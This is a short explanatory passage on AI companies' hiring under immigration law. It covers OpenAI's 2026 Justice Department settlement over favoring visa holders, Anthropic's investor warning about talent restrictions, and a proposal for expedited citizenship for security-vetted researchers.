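American hiring law limits how far employers can favor either visa holders or citizens. In August 2026 OpenAI agreed to pay $3.2 million and change its recruiting after the Justice Department alleged that it had favored visa holders over American workers, according to International Business Times UK's *OpenAI to Pay $3.2M After DOJ Says It Favored Foreign Visa Holders* (2026). The settlement supports the complaint that AI companies sometimes pass over people already entitled to work in the country. But the same law protects most green card holders, so an employer may generally prefer a citizen to one of them only when the two are equally qualified.

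In its October filing, Anthropic warned investors that policies that "restrain the flow of professional and technical talent" could make it harder to hire and keep good people. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Trump's immigration policy is so harmful to talent that Anthropic mentioned it*, treats the warning as a sign of how much harm the immigration policy does. The filing is weaker evidence than that, because it does not report how many people have turned down jobs.

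Congress could reconcile the two positions by offering faster citizenship to a limited number of researchers who first passed an investigation as thorough as the one for a clearance. This would give the country more researchers it could clear. Immigration law already lets the government waive the usual residence period for foreigners who have made an extraordinary contribution to national security or intelligence, but for no more than five people a year.
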